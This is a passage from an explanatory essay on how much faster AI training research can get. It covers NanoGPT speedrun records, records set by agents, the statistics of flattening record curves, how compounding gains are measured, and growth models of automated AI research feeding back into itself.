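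Several smaller records also depended on details of the test. Contestants saved time by widening the attention windows only for validation, by fitting a limit in the attention kernel to the number of documents typical of FineWeb, and by ruling out token sequences that cannot occur. A commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* compared the contest to a hobbyist's work on growing a common bacterium more efficiently, which the commenter thought unlikely to help professionals much, though Muon has helped them.

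There is some evidence that lookup helps larger models too. In 2024 Jiacheng Liu and colleagues built an index of 5 trillion tokens that finds the longest earlier match for any text. When they mixed its predictions with those of language models, the loss on existing text fell, even for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. But they warned that the mixture could still make a model worse at writing new text, because a misleading match can send it off course.

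The trained table in the 39.9-second record looks like a general method that also suits the contest. The 6.7-second record is a real advance in predicting web text quickly, but it doesn't show a sixfold cut in the compute needed for a useful model. People mostly want language models for questions whose answers don't appear word for word in the training text. A larger model also memorizes more of the common phrases without hints, so the hints would help it less. A good test would take a hinted model and an ordinary one with the same loss and compare them on reasoning or coding problems. If the hinted model did clearly worse, much of the sixfold gain would be specific to the contest.

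The two records count against Dettmers's argument that a refinement can be only somewhat better than the idea it refines. Bigram Hash Embedding saved 5.3%. The two records used close relatives of the same idea. The one with larger tables saved 41%, although it included many other changes, and the one with ready-made hints saved 83%.

### Records set by agents

Agents could not always repeat even what people had already done. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turned the contest's early history into 19 tasks. In each task, the agent received one record's training script and had to reproduce the next record's speed-up. Some agents also got hints, ranging from pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English) to a description in the style of a research paper. The benchmark measured the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovered. For example, if people had cut the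 time from 200 to 190 seconds and the agent cut it to 196, the agent would score 40%. The best agents of the time recovered less than half of the human speed-up, although the improvements were already public.

By March 2026, the official history included four records credited jointly to an agent system and a person. Brunborg's list gives the time each record saved.

| Agent system | Change | Time in seconds | Cut |
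| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiverge | Faster distributed training, better gating of skip connections | 159.4 to 157.5 | 1.2% |
| Locus | Fused kernel for calculating the loss | 106.9 to 105.9 | 0.9% |
| Aster | Better memory access in kernels | 92.1 to 91.7 | 0.5% |
| Station | Higher minimum learning rate, short texts early in training | 91.0 to 89.8 | 1.3% |

Together the four cut the time by 4%. METR rated all of them shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. It adds that they look much like a random sample of recent human records, so four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people. The sizes of their gains are consistent with this, since the median record of the period cut the time by about 1%. Station also found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting for the size of the attention window, a bug that people had missed for months.

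It is unclear how much of this work the agents did alone. The teams didn't disclose how much compute they used, how many attempts failed or how closely people directed the search. Prime Intellect's runs on the step-count track are better documented on these points.

A larger result followed in June 2026. In a post collected in Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026), Yiping Wang wrote that the AI company Recursive had improved the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. That 3% cut would be larger than all but six of the 35 that brought the record down to 67.56 seconds. Brunborg's list goes directly from 79.2 to 76.26 and doesn't include 77.34, so the organizers may have timed the entry differently or recorded a competing one first. Even so, within about a year agents had gone from recovering less than half of known improvements to competing to find new ones.

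## What a flattening record curve can and cannot prove

In almost any search, new records become rarer or bring smaller improvements, whether or not a limit exists, so a flattening curve is weak evidence that a limit is near. When the NanoGPT speedrun stalled in early 2025, some people thought it was close to a limit.

### Why records become rare without a limit

Suppose contestants make n independent tries, and each try's time comes from the same fixed distribution. Any of the first k tries is equally likely to be the fastest of them, so the chance that try number k sets a record is 1/k. The expected number of records in n tries is therefore

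1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

That is about 7.5 records in 1,000 tries and 9.8 in 10,000, so the last 9,000 tries add only two or three. The result is the same for any continuous distribution, including one that allows times arbitrarily close to zero. *Extremes and Records* (Sabhapandit, 2019) calls this case a useful null model, meaning a baseline to compare real records with.

Long waits are normal too. A record set on try 1,000 still stands at try M if the fastest of all M tries is among the first 1,000, and the chance of that is 1,000/M. The record has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 tries and a one-in-ten chance of surviving another 9,000. The average wait for the next record is infinite, because the rare long waits are so long. *Records in a changing world* concludes that, in this sense, records are predictable only with hindsight.

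How far the best time falls depends on the distribution's lower tail, the small share of tries with exceptionally fast times. Sabhapandit derives three cases for the largest of n values, which apply to speedruns if we use speeds instead of times. In the first, the chance of exceeding a given speed falls as a power of that speed. In the second, it falls exponentially, and in the third, there is a maximum speed. The table gives made-up examples of typical best times, all set to 100 seconds after 100 tries.

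| Tries | Power-law tail | Exponential tail | Floor at 50 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 56 | 67 | 66 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 50 | 55 |
| 100,000 | 18 | 40 | 52 |

All three searches produce the same expected number of records. After 1,000 tries, the search with an exponential tail and the search with a floor are only a second apart, even though the first can keep improving indefinitely and the second can save at most 16 more seconds. Random search over the hyperparameters of a fixed method has a floor, because the method has a lowest achievable loss.

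In real speedruns, contestants build on the current record instead of starting afresh, so the null model doesn't describe them. By the formula above, the 77 records that METR counted up to March 2026 would have taken about 10³³ independent tries. The null model shows that a record curve can flatten without a limit, but it can't forecast the contest.

### Power laws in video game records

The NanoGPT contest takes its name from video game speedrunning, in which players try to finish a game as fast as possible. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied 1,731 world records from 25 categories of video game speedrun. They used every category with at least 50 records among the 100 most popular games on the site speedrun.com. Their model is

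size of improvement t ≈ A × t^β × a random factor

where the size is the logarithm of the old time divided by the new one, which for small gains is almost the same as the percentage cut. Each category has its own A and β, but the model assumes that these vary around a common average, so a category with few records can borrow information from the others. If β is −1, the 40th improvement is typically a quarter as large as the 10th.

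The model implies a floor only if β is below −1. In that case, all future improvements add up to a finite total, and the record approaches some time above zero. If β is −1 or higher, the total grows without limit and the record approaches zero.

Fitting the model to the first 10 records in each category gave an average β of −1.30 (95% confidence interval −1.51 to −1.08), which points clearly to a floor. Fitting it to the first 50 records of the same 25 categories gave −0.93 (−1.01 to −0.86), an interval mostly in the range that implies no floor. The early records would have misled anyone who used this model to look for a floor. The later estimate is also incomplete, since nobody can finish a game in zero seconds. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that they can't tell from the data whether the typical category is approaching a floor.

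The model was better at predicting the next improvements. From the first 10 records in each category, it predicted the sizes of the 1,481 later improvements with an average error of 0.59%, compared with 0.77% for always predicting no improvement. Its advantage was much smaller, 3.20% against 3.33%, on a measure that penalizes large errors more heavily, because a few big improvements that no model predicted dominate that measure.

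Large jumps are rare in this model but possible. The random factor varies so much that the middle 95% of improvements at any point span a roughly 54-fold range in size. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that an improvement ten times larger than recent ones comes about once in 50 records. A few games also had trend breaks, where slow progress suddenly sped up for a while, which the model isn't meant to explain.

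Erdil and Sevilla also applied the approach to 435 machine-learning benchmarks, using data up to 2021. Improvements shrank more slowly there, with β around −0.5, and showed no sign of a floor. They still suspect that most of these benchmarks have one, because even the best possible model would make some errors. A rival statistical model, in which improvements shrink exponentially, predicted the results almost as well as the power law (an error of 17.3% against 16.9%). Only the exponential model implies a floor, but the longest series had just 13 improvements, too few to tell which model is right.

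### Two curves that fit the same records

The same difficulty arises with two simple formulas for the record time:

T = a × n^(−b)

T = floor + a × n^(−b)

Here n is the total effort so far, in any unit. The first curve falls towards zero and the second towards the floor. The table compares an example of each, with times in seconds.

| Effort n | 200 × n^(−0.3) | 30 + 214 × n^(−0.48) |
| --- | --- | --- |
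| 10 | 100.2 | 100.9 |
| 20 | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| 30 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| 40 | 66.1 | 66.4 |
| 100 | 50.2 | 53.5 |
| 1,000 | 25.2 | 37.8 |
| 10,000 | 12.6 | 32.6 |

Between 10 and 40 units of effort, the curves never differ by more than 1%, which is about the improvement from one typical speedrun record. Someone at n = 40 couldn't tell them apart. Yet the second curve leaves headroom of only 2.2, while the first curve's headroom is unlimited. To distinguish them, researchers would need several times more effort than they had already spent, and by then the forecast would be less useful.

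### What else bends the curve

The example assumes that we know n, but in real contests nobody records the total effort. Erdil and Sevilla point out that if the number of tries per month and the distribution they come from can both vary freely, a model of random tries can fit any series of falling records. Progress may slow because the records are near a floor or because people have lost interest. Even steady progress doesn't prove that there is plenty of room left, since contestants may be working ever harder for each gain.

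Failed attempts would reveal some of this, but the record list omits them. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how three students in a Yale class ran dozens of failed experiments, mostly on optimizers, activation functions and training schedules. They then found a small change to the attention mechanism that let them train for 30 fewer steps, and the record fell by 0.6 seconds to 81.2. Brunborg's list shows this as a 0.7% cut and a PyTorch upgrade the year before as a 2.4% cut, but it doesn't show how much work either took. On the step-count track, Prime Intellect's agents made about 10,000 runs, only a few of which became records.

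Rule changes also move the curve. The speedrun's new timing method alone added 3.8 seconds to the standing record, about one and a half times the average improvement from a new record.

Fixed overhead also matters more as runs get shorter. Suppose every run spends 3 seconds on work that doesn't depend on the training method, such as loading the first data. A method that halves the remaining time cuts a 180-second run by 49%, to 91.5 seconds, but a 6.7-second run by only 28%, to 4.85 seconds. The curve would flatten even if new methods were as good as ever. A curve fitted to such records might show a floor near 3 seconds, but engineers could lower that floor by loading the data faster.

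### An extrapolation that failed

The speedrun's record curve can be tested against later progress. The 70 records that brought the time down to 67.56 seconds cut it by an average of 1.4% each. Under the video game pattern, with β near −1, the cuts in the second half of those records should have been about half as large as those in the first, but they didn't shrink. A forecaster could reasonably have assumed that later records would keep cutting 1.4% each, with no lower limit on the time.

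The number of further records needed to reach a time T at that rate is

ln(67.56 / T) / 0.0141

By this estimate, reaching 39.9 seconds would take about 37 records, and reaching 6.7 seconds about 164. At the earlier pace, 164 records would have taken around three years. If Brunborg's time stands, contestants reached 6.7 seconds in two records and less than two months. Even a forecast without a floor was far too pessimistic, and any forecast with a floor above 6.7 seconds would have been wrong however much time it allowed.

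These two records were larger jumps than Erdil and Sevilla's model can easily explain, even though it allows for random variation. Measured by the logarithm of the speed-up, the first was about 50 times the median step of the previous 35, and the second about 180 times. With the amount of random variation they found in video games, a step 50 times the typical size should come less than once in several thousand records, so two such large steps in a row look more like a break in the trend than chance.

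### Whether a curve describes only one class of methods

Someone who believes in diminishing returns can reply that the flattening was real for the methods the curve covered. For 70 records, contestants had worked on making a neural network learn faster on GPUs, whereas Brunborg's gain came from a lookup table that needs no training. A trend in one class of methods needn't predict the gains from another, just as the results of tuning AdamW as well as possible don't show how well Muon would perform.

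This is a good defence of the curve, and it fits the 6.7-second record well. It fits the 39.9-second record less well, because several of that record's techniques had precedents among the previous 70 records, including 8-bit arithmetic, hashed lookup tables and dropped layers. A forecaster could call that record a change of class only by drawing the boundary after seeing the result. A claim about a class of methods is testable only if the forecaster specifies beforehand which methods belong to the class.

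The reply also greatly weakens the argument against acceleration. That argument is about where automated research will end up, and research can move from one class to another. If a curve is valid only within a class, it can't show whether agents will find the next class, how soon, or how large the gain will be. It can still support the narrower claim that agents who only refine the current method will progress slowly.

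### What would identify a real floor

The most convincing evidence for a floor comes from sources other than records, such as hardware limits. In January 2025, anyone could have calculated, without seeing another record, that eight H100s need at least 34 seconds to do the arithmetic in the three-minute recipe. That bound still holds for that recipe, and Brunborg got below 34 seconds by doing less arithmetic.

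Proving a floor for the whole contest would mean showing that no method can reach a loss of 3.28 with less than a certain amount of computation. No known bound of this kind comes close to current records.

Without a proof, complete data would be more informative than a list of winners. Lourie, He and Cho could describe the loss surface near its minimum because they used all their random runs, including the bad ones. Speedrun participants could similarly log every attempt and the compute it used. A floor would be plausible if several teams started from different methods, each put in ten times as much effort as before, and all ended near the same time. It would be less plausible if the teams had all copied the same recipe, because the recipe could be what was holding them back.

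## When many small gains add up

If each of 100 changes makes training 1% faster, and each still works with the others in place, training becomes about 2.7 times as fast (1.01¹⁰⁰). An agent that found one such change a day would reach that speedup in 100 days and a 7.3-fold speedup in 200. This assumes that later gains are about as large as earlier ones, and that all of them hold when the changes are combined and applied to a bigger model.

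### When the total stays finite

Logarithms turn gains that multiply into gains that add. If change number k makes training s_k times as fast, call g_k = ln s_k its log gain. For small gains this is almost the same as the percentage, since ln 1.01 = 0.00995. After n changes,

total speed-up = e^(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_n)

The total has a ceiling exactly when the log gains have a finite sum.

Suppose each log gain is a fixed fraction q of the one before. The sum is then

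g₁ + q g₁ + q² g₁ + … = g₁ / (1 − q)

If the first gain is 10% (g₁ = 0.0953) and q = 0.9, the sum is 0.953, so the total cannot exceed e^0.953 = 2.59, however many changes follow.

Now suppose the k-th log gain is g₁/k. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than a half, and so is the sum of the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. But it grows only about as fast as ln n, so the total speed-up grows roughly as n^g₁. With the same first gain of 10%, doubling the speed-up takes about 1,400 times as many changes.

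| Changes | Every gain is 1% | Each log gain is 90% of the last | The k-th log gain is g₁/k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.86 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 2.70 | 2.59 | 1.64 |
| 1,000 | about 21,000 | 2.59 | 2.04 |
| 10,000 | more than 10⁴³ | 2.59 | 2.54 |

Total gains are therefore limited only if the log gains shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, as in the third column. Gains proportional to 1/k shrink slightly too slowly, so their sum grows without limit. Still, the 1/k series overtakes the capped one only after about 12,000 changes, so proving that total gains have no limit wouldn't prove that they are large in practice.

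The gains in the 1% column can't continue forever either. About 5,550 of them would reduce a training run of 10²⁴ FLOPs to a single FLOP. Some limit must exist, and the dispute is about whether it is close enough to matter.

Real searches don't clearly follow any one column. The speedrun's cuts stayed near 1.4% for 70 records. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) analyzes 10,469 automated experiments and finds that the rate of new improvements fell as a power law. A power law can give a finite or an infinite total, depending on its exponent. In this search, though, the improvements had to run out eventually because there were only 108,000 possible designs.

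### When gains interact

Speed-ups measured one at a time don't multiply if they remove the same waste. Suppose a run takes 100 seconds, and its GPUs spend 20 of them waiting for data. One engineer saves 15 seconds by loading the data faster, and another saves 15 by loading it while the GPUs compute. Each change alone gives a speed-up of 1.18. Together they give at most 1.25, not the 1.38 you get by multiplying, because there are only 20 seconds of waiting to remove.

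Changes can also help each other. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter, 2026) describes a contest to quickly train nanoTabPFN, a small model that learns from synthetic tables how to make predictions about new ones. Contestants use one Nvidia L40S GPU and must match the average score of a random forest, a standard older method, on 38 classification tasks. Eight records cut the time from 74.32 to 0.92 minutes, an 81-fold speed-up. The model needed 22 times fewer synthetic tables and processed each one about 3.7 times as fast. The starting code had a lot of room for improvement, since it did all its arithmetic at 32-bit precision.

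The largest step, from 54.41 to 10.10 minutes, combined several changes. Öztürk and colleagues added each change alone to the previous record, then removed each one alone from the new record. The times from these runs give two speed-ups for each change.

| Change | Speed-up when added alone | Speed-up within the full set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate 10 times higher | 1.73 | 3.23 |
| Rewritten attention code | 1.40 | 2.21 |
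| Wider layers, fewer attention heads | 1.19 | 1.53 |
| 16-bit training | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Faster mode for 32-bit multiplication | 1.21 | 0.94 |
| 16-bit evaluation | 1.11 | 0.88 |

Multiplying the gains in the middle column predicts a 4.2-fold speed-up, but the actual speed-up was 5.4-fold. Part of the difference may come from moving the normalization layers, a change in the record that the tests didn't isolate. The last two changes helped when added alone, yet the finished recipe ran faster without them. This could be chance, because repeated runs of the record had a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes. Prime Intellect's agents improved their recipe by removing parts, which is better evidence that a change can become harmful once others are added.

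### How noise passes for a gain

An agent that tries thousands of changes will sometimes keep useless ones because of a lucky run. Suppose it tries 700 changes that do nothing, and keeps any that beats its best score so far. It will keep about seven, according to the formula for records among independent tries, and its best score will be about three standard deviations better than the code's true average. Later changes have to beat that lucky score, so the agent will miss real gains.

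A commenter in a Hacker News thread posted by simonpure noticed that the last "kept improvement" in the plot of Karpathy's first published autoresearch run was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. A seed only sets the random numbers a run starts from, and the new seed gave no benefit in a later session.

The error in a measured gain can be much larger than the real gain. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports experiments with GEPA, a program that rewrites a language model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. On two text-classification tasks, GEPA started from instructions that were already good. When it chose between versions using only 16 test items, the apparent gain was 25 percentage points on both tasks, but the real gains, measured on fresh items, were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 items, the apparent gains fell to 3.0 and 3.7 points, and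 the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9.

Hardware also adds noise. When Öztürk and colleagues reran one record's unchanged code, the median time was 6.06 minutes instead of 7.57, because the machines in their cluster vary in speed. When they tested the next record's new normalization layer alone, training took 6.32 minutes, which is 1.2 times as fast as the 7.57-minute measurement but slightly slower than the 6.06-minute one.

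### Autoresearch on nanochat

Karpathy's larger experiment in March 2026 carried the same risk, but he also retested the result on a different model. The experiment used nanochat, his compact code for training a small chatbot. Nanochat's leaderboard records how long eight H100s take to train a model that beats GPT-2 on CORE, an average over 22 tests. Identical runs can differ enough to change whether the model beats GPT-2. In one set of seven listed in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, four did and three didn't.

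The agent ran about 700 experiments on a 12-layer model whose code Karpathy had already tuned by hand, and kept about 20 changes. According to Schmid, in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, the agent found that the attention mechanism lacked a scaling factor and spread its attention too widely, that one group of parameters had no regularization (a penalty that keeps parameters small), and that several optimizer settings were poorly tuned.

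Karpathy then put the changes into a 24-layer model, and the time to beat GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, a speed-up of 1.12. Five identical runs averaged 0.2690 on CORE, well above GPT-2's 0.2565, so the combined gain was real. The test doesn't show that all 20 changes contributed. According to nanochat, the amount of training text fell from 9.5 to 8.7 tokens per parameter. That accounts for about 8 percentage points of the 11% reduction, and faster processing of each token accounts for the other 3.

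In the discussion under hopechong's *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026), a commenter asked Karpathy what the agent had found that ordinary tuning software would have missed. Karpathy pointed to a second round that cut training time from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. He had told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun, and besides tuning settings, it wrote new parts for the model, some of which helped. On a log scale, the second round's speedup was about three quarters of the first's. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, the total speedup from all rounds would be only 1.6x, but two rounds are too few to establish a pattern.

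Other people have since run the same loop, with mixed results. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud GPUs, gave an agent 16 GPUs for eight hours. The agent submitted about 910 experiments and lowered the loss from 1.003 to 0.974 bits per byte of text. The loss fell by 0.022, 0.004, 0.002, 0.001 and less than 0.0001 in five successive phases, so the total gain appears to be approaching a limit. Three of the GPUs were faster H200s, on which identical settings scored about 0.005 better because the model completed more training steps in the five minutes allowed. If the agent compared scores across chips, that difference alone could explain the gains in the third and fourth phases.

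In *Rehearse* (2026), five repetitions of the plain loop, each with 100 half-hour experiments, lowered the loss by an average of 7.1%. The loop had achieved 3.3% by experiment 30, so more than half of the improvement came later, although the gain per experiment had halved. When the agent proposed several ideas and predicted which would work best before running one, the final improvement rose to 8.4%. Proposing several ideas and running the first gave 6.9%, so the benefit came from choosing better experiments.

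*AutoScientists* (2026) describes a harder test, in which the agents started from a recipe that 50 earlier experiments had improved. A single agent running Karpathy's loop kept none of its 100 changes. A team of agents kept seven in 93 experiments and lowered the loss from 0.9777 to 0.9730. One of the seven only recalibrated the starting score to allow for noise, so at most six were improvements to the code. Still, the team's result suggests that the recipe could be improved further, even though the single agent had failed to do so.

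Gains are larger where less tuning has been done. Kahn reports a possible example from Tobias Lütke, who runs the online-shopping company Shopify. Lütke wrote on X that 37 experiments run overnight, on a model that used internal company data, improved performance by 19%.

### How GPT-2 became 600 times cheaper to train

Over several years, gains of every size can add up to a great deal. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimates that OpenAI paid about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, using 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week at $8 an hour each. In January 2026, nanochat beat GPT-2's CORE score in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

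Cheaper hardware accounts for part of this. A TPU v3 device that rented for $8 an hour peaked at about 420 trillion FLOPs per second. An H100 costs about $3 an hour and peaks at 989 trillion in BF16, so a dollar buys 6.3 times as much peak arithmetic. Using the H100's 8-bit peak would double that to 12.6, but the $73 run used 16 bits. Dividing 600 by 12.6 and by 6.3 leaves a factor of roughly 50 to 95 for everything else, or 1.7 to 1.9 a year.

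Most of the remainder seems to come from doing less arithmetic. The $73 run used 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The number of tokens GPT-2 trained on is uncertain, but if it was about 100 billion, GPT-2 needed around 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or about 20 times as many. Part of the reduction comes from better training text rather than better algorithms.

The cost kept falling after Karpathy made his estimate. At the same hourly price, the 1.65-hour run of March 2026 cost about $40, less than a thousandth of the 2019 figure. The largest reduction between his estimate and that run came from switching to an Nvidia dataset called ClimbMix, which cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. On a log scale, this gain was 2.7 times as large as the combined gain from the agent's 20 changes. Karpathy had already tried three other datasets, and each had made the results worse.

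### Whether gains carry over to larger models

Companies care about models thousands of times larger than the ones in these contests, so a set of improvements found on small models is worth less to them if the gains shrink with size. If each of the hundred 1% gains shrinks to about 0.5% on a large model, the combined gain is 1.6x instead of 2.7x. If 80 of them carry over in full and the other 20 become 1% losses, it is 1.8x.

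Tuned settings are the most likely to fail when the model's size changes. Karpathy had tuned nanochat's batch size to 0.5 million tokens on a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model did better with 1 million. He replaced the fixed number with a rule that calculates the batch size from the model's depth. The project now accepts only changes that work at every depth.

Even a small change in training length can reverse the ranking of two settings. In SkyPilot's experiment, letting the learning rate fall to 3% of its peak sometimes worked better than 5% on the H100s. On the H200s, which completed about 9% more steps in the same time, 3% always did worse. An agent that tests ideas in five-minute runs may similarly favor changes that speed up early learning but do nothing for a run that lasts weeks.

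The evidence for methods is better. The NanoGPT speedrun's repository includes training curves for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times the contest's usual size. The contest's improvements helped this model almost as much as they help the small one. The speedrun also has a separate track for a 350-million-parameter model, where most of the progress came from scaling up changes that contestants had found on the small model. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, still expects that some of the changes won't scale, and none of them clearly becomes more beneficial with scale.

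In the nanoTabPFN contest, Öztürk and colleagues tested the record recipe with longer training instead of a larger model. They ran it for 71 minutes, about as long as the original code needed to reach the target. Its average score rose to 0.822, compared with 0.807 for the original, so the changes did more than help the model reach one particular score faster.

Muon is the speedrun technique that has transferred most widely. It cut nanoTabPFN's training time by 27% with nearly the same settings as in the speedrun, even though tables are very different from text. When Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024, they reported that a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached GPT-2's level in 10 hours on eight H100s, compared with 13.3 hours using AdamW. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 then used Muon on models hundreds or thousands of times larger than the speedrun's.

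When scaling Muon up for Kimi K2, Moonshot AI found that attention scores could grow until training became unstable. Its engineers added a step that shrinks the relevant parameters whenever those scores pass a limit. The size of Muon's advantage on large models is still disputed, as the conflicting results of Wen and Qiu show.

Muon is also a favorable example, since people noticed it because it worked at scale. Companies don't publish lists of the speedrun changes they tried and dropped. They also can't check a hundred 1% gains one by one on a model that takes weeks to train, since distinguishing each gain from noise would take several full runs. It is more practical to move the whole set to a larger model and measure the total gain, as Karpathy did. However, this won't reveal harmful changes if the others outweigh them.

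## What happens when saved compute is spent on more research

A lab that adopts a set of speed-ups can train the same models with less compute and spend the rest on more experiments. Some of these will find further speed-ups, which free more compute. The reply to the case against acceleration depends on this loop. But ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and progress accelerates only if research grows fast enough to more than offset this.

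### A growth model for software

Most models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for whole economies. Applied to AI software, and leaving out a constant that sets the units, it is

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency. When it doubles, a lab needs half the compute for the same result. R is research input, which combines people, AI agents and experiment compute into one number. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling R makes progress only 1.5 times as fast, because researchers working in parallel partly repeat each other's work. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows its effect:

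growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

Every improvement in A lowers the growth rate unless R rises to make up for it.

The returns parameter is r = λ/β. If R stays constant, A is proportional to (R^λ × t)^(1/β) after a long time t. Multiplying R by a factor H therefore makes the growth rate of A jump at first and then fall back, and in the long run A is H^(λ/β), or H^r, times larger than it would otherwise have been.

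### What a one-time gain is worth

A training run at 40% utilization could increase its throughput by a factor of 1.75 if the practical maximum is 70%. The direct benefit is that each run would need only about 57% as much chip time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that pace, a factor of 1.75 equals ln 1.75 / ln 3 = 0.51 years of progress, or about six months.

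The lab can also run 1.75 times as many experiments. How much this speeds up research depends on how much research relies on compute. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, Forethought, 2025) simulates automated AI research. At its median settings, research input, R, is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. R then rises by a factor of √1.75 = 1.32, so research is 1.32 times as fast if nobody duplicates work and 1.18 times as fast with the simulation's λ of 0.6.

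Researchers interviewed for the AI 2027 forecast guessed that having ten times less compute would slow their progress by 40%. If research speed is proportional to a power of compute, the exponent is 0.22, and a 1.75x efficiency gain would make research 1.13 times as fast.

The next table shows the effect over time, using Forethought's medians of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25. It assumes that when the throughput gain arrived, the lab was already tripling software efficiency every year by continuing to add people and chips.

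| Years after the gain | Growth rate relative to before | Extra software efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.88 |
| Long run | 1.00 | 1.96 |

Faster research uses up the available ideas sooner, which brings the growth rate back to its old level, but the lab keeps its lead. With r = 2.4, that lead is a factor of 1.32^2.4 = 1.96. Multiplied by the direct gain of 1.75x, it makes the lab 3.4 times as efficient as it would have been, equal to about 13 months of progress at the old pace. Much of this gain takes several years to arrive.

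### Closing the loop

In that calculation, the extra software efficiency doesn't feed back into research. Suppose it does, but the experiments look only for more throughput. With the old amount of experiment compute, agents would need 12 months to find the full 1.75x. Each gain gives them more compute for the rest of the search, but even having all 1.75x from the first day would make research 1.32 times as fast, so the search would still take nine months. The feedback therefore saves less than three months, and the search still ends at 1.75x.

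Algorithmic gains have no such nearby cap. Better methods let a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, and perhaps more experiments too. Let f be the percentage by which research input grows when software efficiency grows by 1%. If a first improvement raises ln A by g, it raises ln R by f × g, which eventually raises ln A by another f × r × g, and so on. The log gains add up to

g × (1 + fr + (fr)² + (fr)³ + …)

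If f × r is below 1, the sum is finite and equals g / (1 − f × r). With r = 2.4 and f = 0.2, the 1.96-fold lead from the table grows to 3.6-fold. If f × r is above 1, each round adds more than the last, and progress accelerates for as long as f × r stays above 1. In the simplest case, research input grows in proportion to software efficiency, so f is 1 and the threshold is r = 1.

This condition doesn't depend on H, the size of the throughput gain. In this model, a one-time gain can't move a fading loop above the threshold, and a loop already above it would accelerate without the gain.

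Each time A doubles, the time to the next doubling is multiplied by 2^(β − fλ). The table below uses fλ = 0.3, the value at Forethought's medians, and an assumed six months for the first doubling. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, and twenty make it about a million times as efficient.

| f × r | Change in the time per doubling | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
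| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 15% longer each time | 10 years | 50 years |
| 1 | none | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter each time | 4.3 years | 7.3 years |
| 2.4 | 11% shorter each time | 3.1 years | 4.0 years |

A loop just above the threshold looks much like steady growth for years. A throughput gain of 1.75x shortens every time in the table by about 15%, so the million-fold improvement in the last row takes 3.4 years instead of 4.0. Faster kernels could bring an acceleration forward by months but could not cause one.

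The product f × r can also fall as research proceeds, which makes an acceleration temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. If each takes half the compute and AI can improve only one, overall efficiency can at most double, however much AI improves that one.

### Estimates of the returns

Davidson and Houlden assume that AI does all the research, so research labour grows in proportion to software while experiment compute stays fixed. This makes f equal to 0.5 in their square-root formula. Their r is f × r in the notation used here, and their median estimate for that product is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

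| Step | Running estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Doublings of training efficiency per doubling of researchers, in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count better models as extra researchers | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Hold experiment compute fixed | 3 |
| Hold the scale of hardware fixed | 1.7 |
| Let returns worsen until about 2030 | 1.2 |

The hardware adjustment corrects for algorithms that researchers could find only because bigger machines became available. It uses an OpenAI measurement at a fixed level of capability, in which efficiency doubled every 16 months, compared with every 9 months in Epoch AI's data. Most of the other adjustments are based on judgement, and the range runs from a third of the median to three times the median. In the simulation, the returns fall steadily as software nears its limits. Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that at least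 three years of AI progress will fit into one, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years will.

The second step, which doubles the estimate, is hard to check because it requires judging how many extra researchers a smarter model is worth. Forethought quotes a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that a million-fold increase in effective compute might give a lab 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. The increases in number and speed multiply to 4,000, which is 60% of a million-fold gain on a log scale, so the rest would have to come from greater capability.

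An appendix to the Forethought paper avoids this problem by counting only gains in how efficiently AI runs. It starts from the same 1.4 and lowers it to about 1, because a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes the resulting model only two to four times more efficient to run. It then raises the estimate to between 1 and 2 to account for other techniques, such as distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one), removing unneeded parameters, storing parameters in fewer bits and reusing earlier results. But some of these techniques are close to a limit. For example, if a model's parameters are already stored in 4 bits each, that number can be halved at most twice more. If the estimate is above 1 because of such gains, it will drop as they run out.

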